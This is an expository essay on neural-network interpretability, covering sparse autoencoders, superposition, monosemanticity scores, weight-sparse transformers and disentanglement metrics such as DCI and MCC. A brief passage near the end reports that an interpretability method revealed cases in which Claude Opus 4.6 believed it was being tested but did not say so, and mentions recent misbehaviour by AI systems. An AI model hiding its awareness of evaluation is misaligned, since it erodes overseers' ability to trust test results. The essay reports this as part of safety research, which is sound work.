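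In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 features on the compressed codes of generative audio models, including a VAE. They then used linear classifiers to predict pitch, loudness and timbre from the SAE features. Accuracy was 75% to 87% for pitch, with 66 classes, and 17% to 63% for loudness and 17% to 46% for timbre, with 20 classes each. But these are three dense properties of the sort that a disentangled code might contain. The researchers also did not compare these classifiers with ones trained on the original codes, so the experiment cannot show whether the SAEs separated anything that had been mixed.

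Other researchers have applied SAEs to image generators. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) cites superposition as the motive, and *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) follows interpretable concepts through the steps a diffusion model takes to turn noise into a picture. Both study activations inside a large network, which are closer to a language model's activations than to a beta-VAE's short code with a Gaussian prior, so neither paper does much to explain why beta-VAEs fail.

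The role of the prior is easier to test because the prior can be replaced. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) reports that a sparse prior produced sparser codes, generally without making reconstruction worse. This suggests that a VAE does not need a Gaussian prior. It does not show whether the Gaussian prior had been causing superposition, since a sparse latent can still respond to several unrelated things. A direct test would train VAEs with each prior on data that has more known sparse factors than the models have latents, then compare how they arrange those factors.

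### One problem or two

In 2023 an interpretability researcher accused the AI safety community of giving an old problem new names. The critic argued that machine learning researchers had studied "entangled" representations since at least 2012, and that safety researchers later took up the same subject as polysemanticity and superposition while hardly citing the earlier work. In the critic's view, this duplicated effort and cut a generation of researchers off from useful methods.

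*Zoom In* had set the disentangling literature apart because that literature mostly studied generative models. The critic saw no reason for this to matter, since a generative model's encoder can also supply features to a classifier. The critic also complained about an activation function that safety researchers had presented as a way to make neurons clearer. It makes the neurons in a layer compete, which was already an established idea, and the image classifier AlexNet had used a form of it in 2012. The critic did acknowledge that *Toy Models of Superposition* discussed earlier research more thoroughly.

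Some readers agreed and saw the same insularity in other areas of safety research. Others replied that groups often study the same idea under different names, and that their different perspectives can be useful. One doubted that any paper on entanglement had made the same points as the superposition papers or run similar experiments, and asked for concrete cases of wasted work. Another defended reinvention in general, because people do not see every consequence of what they already know and a new framing can reveal some of them. The critic accepted that this can happen but thought the new terms had mainly caused confusion in this case. The critic added that disentanglement research had also produced valuable methods for training more interpretable networks, while the safety community had not.

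The toy model suggests that a method that looks for one latent per factor can succeed when there are no more factors than latents, because some choice of axes separates them. It cannot succeed with the pentagon, where every axis mixes at least four features. Disentanglement methods almost always assume a small number of factors, so they address only the first case. Their usual scores also fail to detect the second, because, according to *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, they measure statistical independence rather than how much a network has compressed its features.

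This reply depends on superposition being common in real networks, which is still uncertain. Where neurons are polysemantic because of rotation, accident or correlation, the critic's description is accurate and the older methods are relevant. Disentanglement and monosemanticity also share an aim, since Bengio and colleagues never required a short code.

Elhage and colleagues traced the term "superposition" to work by Arora and others on word embeddings, which proposed that the vector for a word with several senses is a sum of vectors, one for each sense. They also described their problem as closely related to compressed sensing and to sparse coding, which searches for sparse descriptions of dense data. Sparse coding provided the methods for extracting features from superposition, so research on superposition owes more to sparse coding than to disentanglement. But Elhage and colleagues thought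 disentanglement research could still help design new networks, because a more strongly privileged basis might prevent superposition from forming.

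## Extracting many sparse features

Recovering the pentagon's five features from two numbers takes five readout directions, each with its own threshold. The researchers knew the features in the toy model, but nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn the directions and thresholds from the network's activations alone.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

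Researchers run the network on a large collection of text or images and record the activations of one layer. An encoder turns each recorded activation x into a list of feature values:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the direction along which the encoder reads feature i, and the bias bᵢ acts as a threshold. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the dictionary, which holds one direction dᵢ per feature, plus a constant c:

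x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, which adds up the feature values, and λ sets its weight. Templeton and colleagues multiply each value by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖. Without this factor, an SAE could halve its penalty with no change in output by halving every value and doubling the length of every direction.

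Suppose an SAE has three features for a two-dimensional activation, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, the biases and the constant are zero, and λ = 1. The dot products of the activation (−2.6, −4.3) with the three directions are −2.6, −4.3 and 5. The ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so only feature 3 is active, and the decoder returns 5 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−3, −4). The squared error is 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25 and the penalty is 5, so the loss is 5.25.

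The dictionary could rebuild this activation exactly, with a value of 0.625 for feature 1 and 5.375 for feature 3. But the penalty would then be 6, so the loss is lower with a single active feature and a small error. The penalty also causes training to make active features weaker than they should be. Lowering feature 3 from 5 to 4.5, for example, raises the error to 0.5 but reduces the total loss to 5.

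*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several ways to avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty. It keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so in the example, k = 1 leaves feature 3 at 5. But it allows the same number of features for every input, however complicated. BatchTopK divides a total number of features among many inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The choice of k can matter a great deal. In one test on artificial data with 128 known features, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50.

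### Differences from a beta-VAE

An SAE and a beta-VAE both encode an input, reconstruct it and penalize the code. But a beta-VAE compresses thousands of pixels into about ten latents, while an SAE's code is usually many times longer than the activation it describes. Without a limit on active features, such a long code could copy the activation.

The two penalties also differ in that the KL divergence pushes the latents towards independent Gaussians, whereas the L1 penalty only pushes feature values towards zero. The L1 penalty can even work against separation, because merging features that often occur together lowers it. Two features with perpendicular directions and values of 1 give a penalty of 2, while a single feature for their sum gives about 1.4.

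Rare properties are easier to represent in an SAE than in a beta-VAE. In a beta-VAE, the penalty per occurrence is larger for a rare property than for a common one. In an SAE, a feature adds λ times its value to the loss when it is active and nothing when it is not, so if a common feature is worth encoding, an equally strong rare one is too. Rarity still matters indirectly, because the SAE has fewer examples of a rare property to learn from and a limited number of features.

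Finally, an SAE describes an existing network without changing it. A beta-VAE learns its code during training, and its decoder has to use that code to produce images. An SAE's training loss, however, does not depend on what later layers do with the activations, so researchers have to check separately whether the network uses the features that the SAE finds.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

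In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) carried out the experiment that made SAEs the standard tool. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion of its activations and focused on one with 4,096. They chose SAEs over older dictionary learning methods because SAEs can handle far more data, and because they worried that a more powerful method might recover features that the network itself could not access.

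One member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which was which. The ratings took into account whether the rater had a confident explanation and whether it fitted both the activations and the tokens that the feature made more likely. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not guess what it represented. The median SAE feature scored 12, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. This is a large difference, though it rests on one person's judgement of 162 features and neurons.

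To estimate how much of the layer the features captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstructions. The model's text predictions got worse, but only by 21% as much as when they set the whole layer to zero. With 131,072 features, the figure fell to 5.5%. They warned against taking these percentages at face value, because the remaining errors may come from a long tail of rare features that the SAE has not learned.

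Templeton and colleagues tested the method on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs on activations from halfway through the model's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Each SAE's reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. But many features in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning they never activated over 10 million tokens. Roughly 2% of features were dead in the SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE therefore had only about four times as many live features as the middle one, 11.7 million against 2.7 million.

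Some of the live features responded to quite abstract concepts. One responded to misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme code, as well as to division by zero and invalid inputs, but not to misspellings in ordinary English. The researchers then used steering, which means changing a feature's value while the model runs. When they raised this feature on correct code, Claude produced an error message for a bug that did not exist. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. Raising the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum made Claude describe itself as the bridge.

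Steering results are useful evidence because the researchers chose each feature's name from the text that activates it, not from its effects. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a successful edit does not show how the unedited model works, since the edit can change the answer through a route the model does not normally use. They also recommend adding the SAE's reconstruction error back in after an edit. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of the feature with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction.

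### Judging features without labels

Bricken and colleagues considered it misleading to judge a feature by the inputs that activate it most, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic at their highest activations but respond to other things at lower ones. They therefore showed their rater examples from the whole range of activations. The SAE features were also less consistent when weakly active.

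Automated explanation makes it possible to judge far more features. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude text on which a feature was active, asked it to explain the feature, and had it use the explanation to predict the feature's activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the explanations to pick out the tokens that a feature or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

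A good score on such tests does not prove that the network learned the concept. When Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the result, many features responded to a single token, such as "file". Such features are easy to explain even though the network has learned nothing. The other features made little sense to the researchers, but an automated score averages over all the features. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe later tests in which trained and randomized models received similar average scores in several settings. They recommend testing an explanation on hard cases, such as inputs that resemble examples of the concept but are not examples of it.

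For images, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a MonoSemanticity score that needs neither labels nor explanations. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another:

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

The sums run over all pairs of different images. Here aₙ is the feature's activation on image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity between images n and m according to a separate image encoder. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on two pictures of parrots whose similarity is 0.9, and also responds to a picture of a phone whose similarity to each parrot picture is 0.1. The score is 0.67 if the feature's activation on the phone is 0.2, and falls to 0.37 if that activation is 1.

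To compare the score with human judgement, the researchers showed people pairs of image sets and asked which set was more focused on one thing. The majority answer matched the score in 82.8% of 1,000 questions. Agreement was only 56.6% when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart, but rose to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score is therefore useful for separating clear features from muddled ones, but not for ranking features of similar quality.

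Pach and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Wider SAEs had higher top scores, but even an SAE with only as many features as the layer had neurons scored much higher than the layer. About 90% of its features scored above the original neurons. In every layer they tested, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature of an equally wide SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and type of SAE. They concluded that a sparse code separates concepts better even without extra width.

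The score may exaggerate this advantage because it tends to be low for dense neurons. The rescaling maps a neuron's lowest activation to 0 and its highest to 1. If the activations follow a bell curve, most images get similar weights near the middle, so the score is close to the average similarity of all the images, whatever the neuron responds to. This would be true even of a latent that encoded only brightness. The score is therefore suited to comparing sparse features with one another, but it cannot be used to identify the dense, single-factor coordinates of a disentangled code.

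The MonoSemanticity score also depends on the image encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) reports that the average similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 and 0.07 with DINOv3. The scores followed the same order, so an encoder that embeds all images similarly makes every feature appear more monosemantic. Pach and colleagues used DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3.

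Filus and Pokuciński proposed a score that doesn't need an encoder. For two images that both activate a feature, it divides the number of SAE features active on both by the number active on at least one, then averages this ratio over many pairs. A feature for bird wings should score highly, because images with wings usually activate features for beaks and feathers too. With DINOv3, the new score mostly agreed with the MonoSemanticity score, with correlations above 0.75 in 16 of 18 SAEs. But the new score depends on the other features in the dictionary, and both scores favour concepts that occur in similar scenes. A feature that responded to anything red would be perfectly monosemantic, but it could score poorly because red things such as fire engines and strawberries have little else in common.

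None of these scores measures how often a feature misses its concept. A feature is specific if it fires only on its concept and sensitive if it fires on every instance of it, and monosemanticity requires only specificity. Bricken and colleagues could measure both properties for a feature that responds to Arabic script, because a program can recognise the script from its characters. The feature was very specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature was less sensitive. In a sample of text it missed the prefix "al-" five times, and another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

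Few concepts are as easy to recognise as a script, so Templeton and colleagues had another language model rate about 1,000 passages on which their Golden Gate Bridge feature was active. The strongest activations almost all referred to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires a fair sample of all the ways text can refer to a concept. As a basic check, they tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature was the most active one in each.

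With labels, researchers can compare features and neurons directly. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs reduced the overlap between the units most active for different parts of speech from about 38% to 18%, which still left considerable mixing.

### Why not train a clear network from the start?

An SAE would be unnecessary if the network's own neurons were monosemantic. Bricken and colleagues spent a long time trying to train such networks by making the activations sparse. In the extreme case, they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, which rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

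They explain this with a network that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Each input has exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three tokens. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss even though there is no superposition.

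The result depends on the loss function. The example uses cross-entropy, the loss language models train on, which heavily penalizes giving the correct token a low probability. With squared error, both versions of the neuron have an average loss of 0.5. SAEs train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues expected them to avoid the problem. They concluded that changes to the architecture could not make a language model fully monosemantic, and that extracting the features after training was better.

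Later work suggests this conclusion was too pessimistic about partial success. The sparse transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, which limits how many neurons can be active at once, had much clearer neurons than conventional models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Roughly one activation in four was nonzero, a milder restriction.

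With so few weights, each neuron has only a few connections to examine. Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks and removed everything that each task did not need. The part that remained, called the circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in a conventional model that predicted code equally well. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One of its neurons detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type.

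Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. The circuit for closing nested lists averages a signal from open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers expected the signal to become too weak in long lists. The model did fail on such lists, as did conventional models of similar ability.

These results do not refute the argument about the single neuron, since only some of the units in the quotation-mark circuit were monosemantic on all the training data. The method helps most with understanding the connections, which was the original reason *Zoom In* gave for wanting monosemantic neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of conventional models. With an SAE, researchers still have to work out how the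 network computes one feature from others, and Gao and colleagues note that the resulting circuits may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features.

Weight-sparse models are less efficient than conventional ones. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A possible compromise is to train a sparse model alongside a conventional one that is already trained, with small networks that translate between their activations. Each translator is in effect an SAE whose features are the sparse model's activations, so the approach combines extraction with sparse training. The results so far are preliminary.

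### The programme in late 2026

Interest in SAEs as a route to a complete explanation of a network has declined. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now chooses problems that bear directly on AI safety and measures its progress on them. According to Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, the team's language model research centred on SAEs until the team tried to use them.

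Comparisons with simpler methods help explain the change. Lamsiyah and colleagues review a test of steering a language model to answer in a chosen language. Steering along a direction computed directly from the model's activations scored 84.5, while the corresponding method with SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may account for some of the gap. SAE features also lose much of their apparent advantage as classifier inputs when they are compared with stronger competing methods. However, these tests concern concepts that researchers had already chosen, and an SAE may still help them discover concepts they had not thought of.

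*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) raises a more basic challenge by arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons described in *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in a version with newer architectural improvements and the same size and training data. Neurons in smaller versions of the network represented broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, and did not mix unrelated things.

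Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main function when positive and negative activations were counted separately, and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Goodfire, Cammarata's company, also argues that neurons are already sparse in practice. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its loss by only 2.9%.

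These figures are hard to reconcile with the median neuron score of 0 in Bricken and colleagues' experiment, but the studies differ in almost every respect. Bricken and colleagues examined a tiny model with 512 neurons, whereas these figures come from a large modern model studied with better tools. The standards also differ. Cammarata counts a neuron as having one main job even if it has small related offshoots, and acknowledges that the percentage depends on what counts as a single thing and on how far one looks into weak activations. The claim also has little bearing on the residual stream, where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs, because the residual stream has no neurons. If the claim holds up, though, many features that researchers have extracted from neuron layers may already have been visible in the neurons.

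Anthropic, which did the SAE work on Claude, has also changed direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, but now concentrates on research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's two main reasons are that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less, and that recent misbehaviour by Claude and other systems has created a need to investigate individual incidents.

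A newer method describes activations in text instead of using a fixed dictionary of sparse features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, so nobody has to name features afterwards. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not directly require the descriptions to be true.

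## Scoring the match between features and concepts

When researchers know the factors behind a dataset, they can measure how well a code's features match those factors. "One feature, one concept" means that each feature should represent only one concept (modularity) and that no concept should be spread across more than one feature (compactness).

*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes consistency from restrictiveness, using the example of a generator that draws shapes of different sizes and colours. Suppose one of its latents is meant to control size. The latent is consistent with size if fixing it keeps the size fixed, even when other latents change. It is restricted to size if changing only that latent changes nothing except size. A latent that controls both size and colour can be consistent with size without being restricted to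 it. If two latents each affect only size, both are restricted to size, but neither is consistent with it.

A code that represents every factor can be perfectly modular without being compact only if it has more features than factors. If the numbers are equal and each feature represents only one factor, each factor must have exactly one feature. In a larger code, as Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Disentanglement*, several features can represent the same factor and the code can still be perfectly modular. Requiring compactness separately therefore makes little difference for a small beta-VAE but a great deal for a sparse autoencoder.

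### The importance matrix

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, turned both demands into scores. They train a probe to predict each factor from the whole code and record how much the probe relies on each feature. With L features and K factors, these importances form an L × K matrix R. Rᵢⱼ is the importance of feature i for predicting factor j, and each column sums to 1.

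The importance assigned to each feature depends on the probe. Eastwood and Williams used a lasso and a random forest. A lasso is a linear predictor with an L1 penalty on its weights, and the size of a feature's weight gives its importance. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a feature is important if the trees often split on it.

Modularity measures how concentrated each row is. One first divides the row by its sum, so that its entries become shares Pᵢⱼ, and then computes

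Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ.

The sum is the negative entropy of the shares, with 0 log 0 counted as 0. Dᵢ is 1 if feature i matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all K. The overall score D is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each feature's share of total importance, so unused features do not count.

Compactness applies the same idea to the columns:

Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log_L Rᵢⱼ.

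Cⱼ is 1 if a single feature predicts factor j and 0 if all L features contribute equally. C is the unweighted average of Cⱼ over the factors. Eastwood and Williams call D "disentanglement" and C "completeness".

### Three codes for two factors

Suppose the images in a set vary independently in size and brightness, and each property has four equally common levels. Here are three codes with eight features each.

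The one-to-one code uses one feature for size and one for brightness, and leaves six features unused. Every entry of R is 0 or 1, so D = 1 and C = 1.

The split code has one yes-or-no feature for each of the four levels of size and one for each of the four levels of brightness. If the probe relies equally on the four features for each factor, each feature has an importance of ¼ for its factor. No feature matters for both factors, so D = 1. But each factor is spread over four of the eight features, so C = 1 − log₈ 4 = 1/3.

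In the mixed code, one feature equals size plus brightness, another equals size minus brightness, and the other six are unused. The probe can recover size by adding the two features and brightness by subtracting them, so each feature has an importance of ½ for each factor. D is 0 because each feature's importance is split evenly between the two factors, while C = 1 − log₈ 2 = 2/3 because each factor relies equally on two of the eight features.

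| Code | Corresponds to | D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | The disentangled ideal | 1 | 1 |
| Split | Monosemantic features that divide up each factor | 1 | 1/3 |
| Mixed | Polysemantic features | 0 | 2/3 |

The split code has perfect modularity, and the mixed code has the worst possible. The mixed code is more compact, however, because it needs only two features for each factor, while the split code needs four. A researcher looking for monosemantic features would choose the split code, but a single score that averaged D and C would understate its advantage for that purpose, giving it 2/3 and the mixed code 1/3.

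The 57-feature code for Shapes3D, with one feature for each possible value, is a larger version of the split code. If the probe relies equally on all the features for a factor's values, D is 1 and C is about 0.46. The original code of six numbers scores 1 on both.

These scores also depend on the number of features and factors. Removing the mixed code's six unused features leaves L = 2 and lowers its compactness from 2/3 to 0, below the split code's 1/3. Adding 56 unused features to the split code would raise its compactness to 2/3 without changing the features it uses. Compactness scores are therefore hard to compare between dictionaries of different sizes.

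The modularity score of a feature that mixes factors rises as the list of factors grows. A feature divided evenly between two factors scores 0 if the list has two factors, 0.61 if it has six, and 0.92 if it has 10,000. With a list long enough to cover ordinary text, a polysemantic neuron could score almost as high as a monosemantic one.

### How the probe affects the scores

Carbonneau and colleagues tested a code with two factors and four identical copies of each. A random forest gave a compactness of 0.4, close to the theoretical 1/3. A lasso gave 1.0, the score of a perfectly compact code, because its penalty discourages redundant weights and it used only one of the four copies. The mutual information gap compares only the two most informative dimensions for each factor, so it was 0 with either two or four copies.

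In another test with the lasso, even codes made of random numbers scored above 0.3 for both modularity (D) and compactness (C). These scores therefore mean little unless the probe can predict the factors.

Large codes can inflate modularity scores too. In *DCI-ES* (2022), Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues scored the raw pixels of MPI3D images as if they were a code. With a random forest as the probe, the pixels had a D of 0.84, compared with 0.39 for a beta-VAE, even though individual pixels are not disentangled features. With a small neural network as the probe, the pixels had a D of 0.22 and the beta-VAE 0.46. The pixels probably scored so high with the forest because an image has thousands of them, so the forest can use different pixels for each factor even if every pixel depends on several factors.

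Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found the same tendency with artificial codes whose features were all linear mixtures of the factors. D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 features per factor to about 0.80 with ten, although the features were still mixtures. This is a serious problem for scoring an SAE with thousands of features against a short list of concepts.

### Information, ease of use and size

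D and C describe how a code arranges information about the factors. Informativeness, I, measures how much of that information the code contains, and is 1 minus the probe's average prediction error. All three codes in the example have I = 1, because each determines size and brightness exactly.

Eastwood and colleagues added two more scores. Explicitness, E, measures how powerful a probe has to be to extract the information. They train a series of probes of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plot the error of each. If A is the area between this curve and the lowest error that the code allows, then

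E = 1 − A / [½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*)],

where ℓ_b is the error of a trivial guess and ℓ* is the best possible error, usually 0. E is 1 if the simplest probe already does as well as any other. It is 0 if the error falls in a straight line from ℓ_b to ℓ* as capacity increases.

If the simplest probe is linear, all three example codes have E = 1 as well, so a mixed code can be easy to use. Eastwood and colleagues found the same on MPI3D for a code that mixed the true factors almost evenly. With a neural network probe, its D was only 0.13 and its C 0.22, but I and E were both 1.0. E fell to 0.72 with a random forest, which splits on one feature at a time and so has difficulty undoing a mixture.

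For some purposes, explicitness matters more than modularity. Eastwood and colleagues trained 30 codes and used them for 14 further prediction tasks, such as estimating a random weighted sum of the factors. With linear predictors, performance correlated at 0.96 with explicitness (E) and only 0.15 with modularity (D). With shallow random forests, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.80. Modularity therefore helps a predictor that considers features one at a time, much as a person reading a code does.

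The last score is size, S = K/L. It is 1 when there are as many features as factors and approaches 0 as the code becomes more overcomplete. The three example codes all have S = 2/8 = 0.25, because S counts unused features just like features that divide up a factor. A low S is not necessarily a fault. Eastwood and colleagues report it so that readers can see what a code gains from being larger. They trained ordinary autoencoders of five sizes on MPI3D, which has seven factors:

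| Features | S | I | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Informativeness rises quickly and is almost perfect with ten features. Explicitness dips slightly before it rises. The smallest code may do better than the next one because A is measured from the code's own lowest error, so a code with less information also has less to extract. The later rise comes partly from probe size, since a linear probe with 500 inputs has many more weights than one with ten. The result helps explain the appeal of very long codes, which make information easier to read out even when they add almost no information.

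### What perfect scores guarantee

A code identifies the factors if it recovers them apart from harmless changes. Eastwood and colleagues proved what different combinations of perfect scores imply, assuming that both features and factors are standardised:

| Scores equal to 1 | What the code contains |
|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | The factors themselves, possibly reordered or with their signs reversed |
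| D, C and I | The factors, possibly reordered and each put through its own invertible function |
| I and E | An invertible linear mixture of the factors |

The results that involve E require the simplest probe to be linear. The results that involve D and C also require that the probe completely ignore any feature with an importance of zero. Some common importance measures fail this condition, because a feature that helps on some inputs and hurts on others can have an average importance of zero.

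The results for D and C also require exactly as many features as factors. If D = 1, no row of R has more than one nonzero entry. If C = 1, each column has exactly one nonzero entry, which equals 1 because the column sums to 1. If both scores are 1 and R is square, R is a permutation matrix, which pairs every feature with a different factor.

By the same argument, six rows are empty when there are eight features and two factors. An empty row shows only that the probe could predict the factors without that feature. The feature may be unused, as in the one-to-one code, or it may be a copy that a lasso gave zero weight. Perfect scores for an overcomplete code therefore do not prove that each factor has only one feature.

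### Matching by correlation

Research on identifiability often uses another score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). According to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed it in 2016 to test how well a method recovers the true sources of a signal. One calculates the correlation between every factor and every feature, ignoring the sign, and pairs each factor with a different feature so that the total is as large as possible. The score is the average over the pairs:

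MCC = (1/K) Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, c_π(j))|.

Here zⱼ is factor j and c_π(j) is the feature paired with it. If features outnumber factors, as *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) allows, the extra features remain unpaired.

MCC is highest for a one-to-one match, but it does not separate split codes from mixed codes. The one-to-one code scores 1. In the split code, the feature that best matches size is the one for its lowest or highest level, with a correlation of 0.77. In the mixed code, every used feature has a correlation of 0.71 with each factor. These two scores are close, although the split code is perfectly modular and the mixed code is not modular at all.

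Joshi and colleagues found a similar failure when they spread each factor over several features, such as the sine and cosine of its value. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two features per factor to about 0.65 with ten. All the factors were still recoverable, and D stayed near 1.

Correlated factors cause the opposite error. If size and brightness nearly always rise together, a feature that mixes them can correlate strongly with both. In tests by Joshi and colleagues, correlation between factors raised the MCC of mixed codes as high as 0.97, while D fell close to 0.

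A longer code is also more likely to match a concept by chance. Joshi and colleagues estimate that a random code with L features scores roughly √(2 ln L / n) on n labelled examples, which is about 0.24 for 4,096 features and 300 examples. They recommend reporting a random code's score next to the real code's score.

### Is compactness worth requiring?

Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, argue that a disentangled code should be modular and explicit but need not be compact. Their main example is an object's orientation, which wraps around at 360 degrees. Storing its sine and cosine takes two features but keeps similar views close together, whereas a single number would separate some of them. They also expect compactness to make training harder, because a network that must find a minimal code may get stuck in a poor solution, having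 few acceptable ones instead of the many equivalent ones that redundancy allows.

Eastwood and Williams trained models on pictures of a teapot that varied in colour, elevation and horizontal rotation. Using a random forest, they found that a beta-VAE had a compactness of at least 0.90 for each of the three colour components, but only 0.28 for rotation. InfoGAN scored higher on rotation, at 0.59, and two of its latents resembled the sine and cosine of the angle.

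Carbonneau and colleagues add that many useful factors have several parts. The lighting of a scene includes the position, direction, colour, size and intensity of each lamp. A speaker's voice includes pitch, speed and other qualities that even experts cannot list. It makes little sense to demand a single feature for "lighting" or "voice", and researchers could measure compactness fairly only after breaking each factor into simple quantities.

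There are also good arguments for preferring compact codes. Ridgeway and Mozer themselves accept that such codes are easier to interpret. In *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2020) describe a failure they call factor disintegration, in which several independent latents each carry part of one factor. They trained a VAE on Shapes3D and found that two latents shared object hue, each controlling a different part of its range. The correlation between the two latents was only 0.017, so a penalty on dependence between latents would not have prevented the split. Cheng and colleagues warn that a model could use unnecessarily many latents for one factor in this way. Hue is circular, so it may need two latents anyway, to store its sine and cosine, but these two latents divided up its range instead.

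A lack of compactness also limits what a person can conclude from one feature. If ten features share a concept, an active one can show that the concept is present, but an inactive one does not show that it is absent. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature had this problem, since a different feature responded to the prefix it missed. Removing a concept from a model would also require finding all ten features. This problem arises in practice in language models. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that features usually respond to one concept but concepts are spread over many features.

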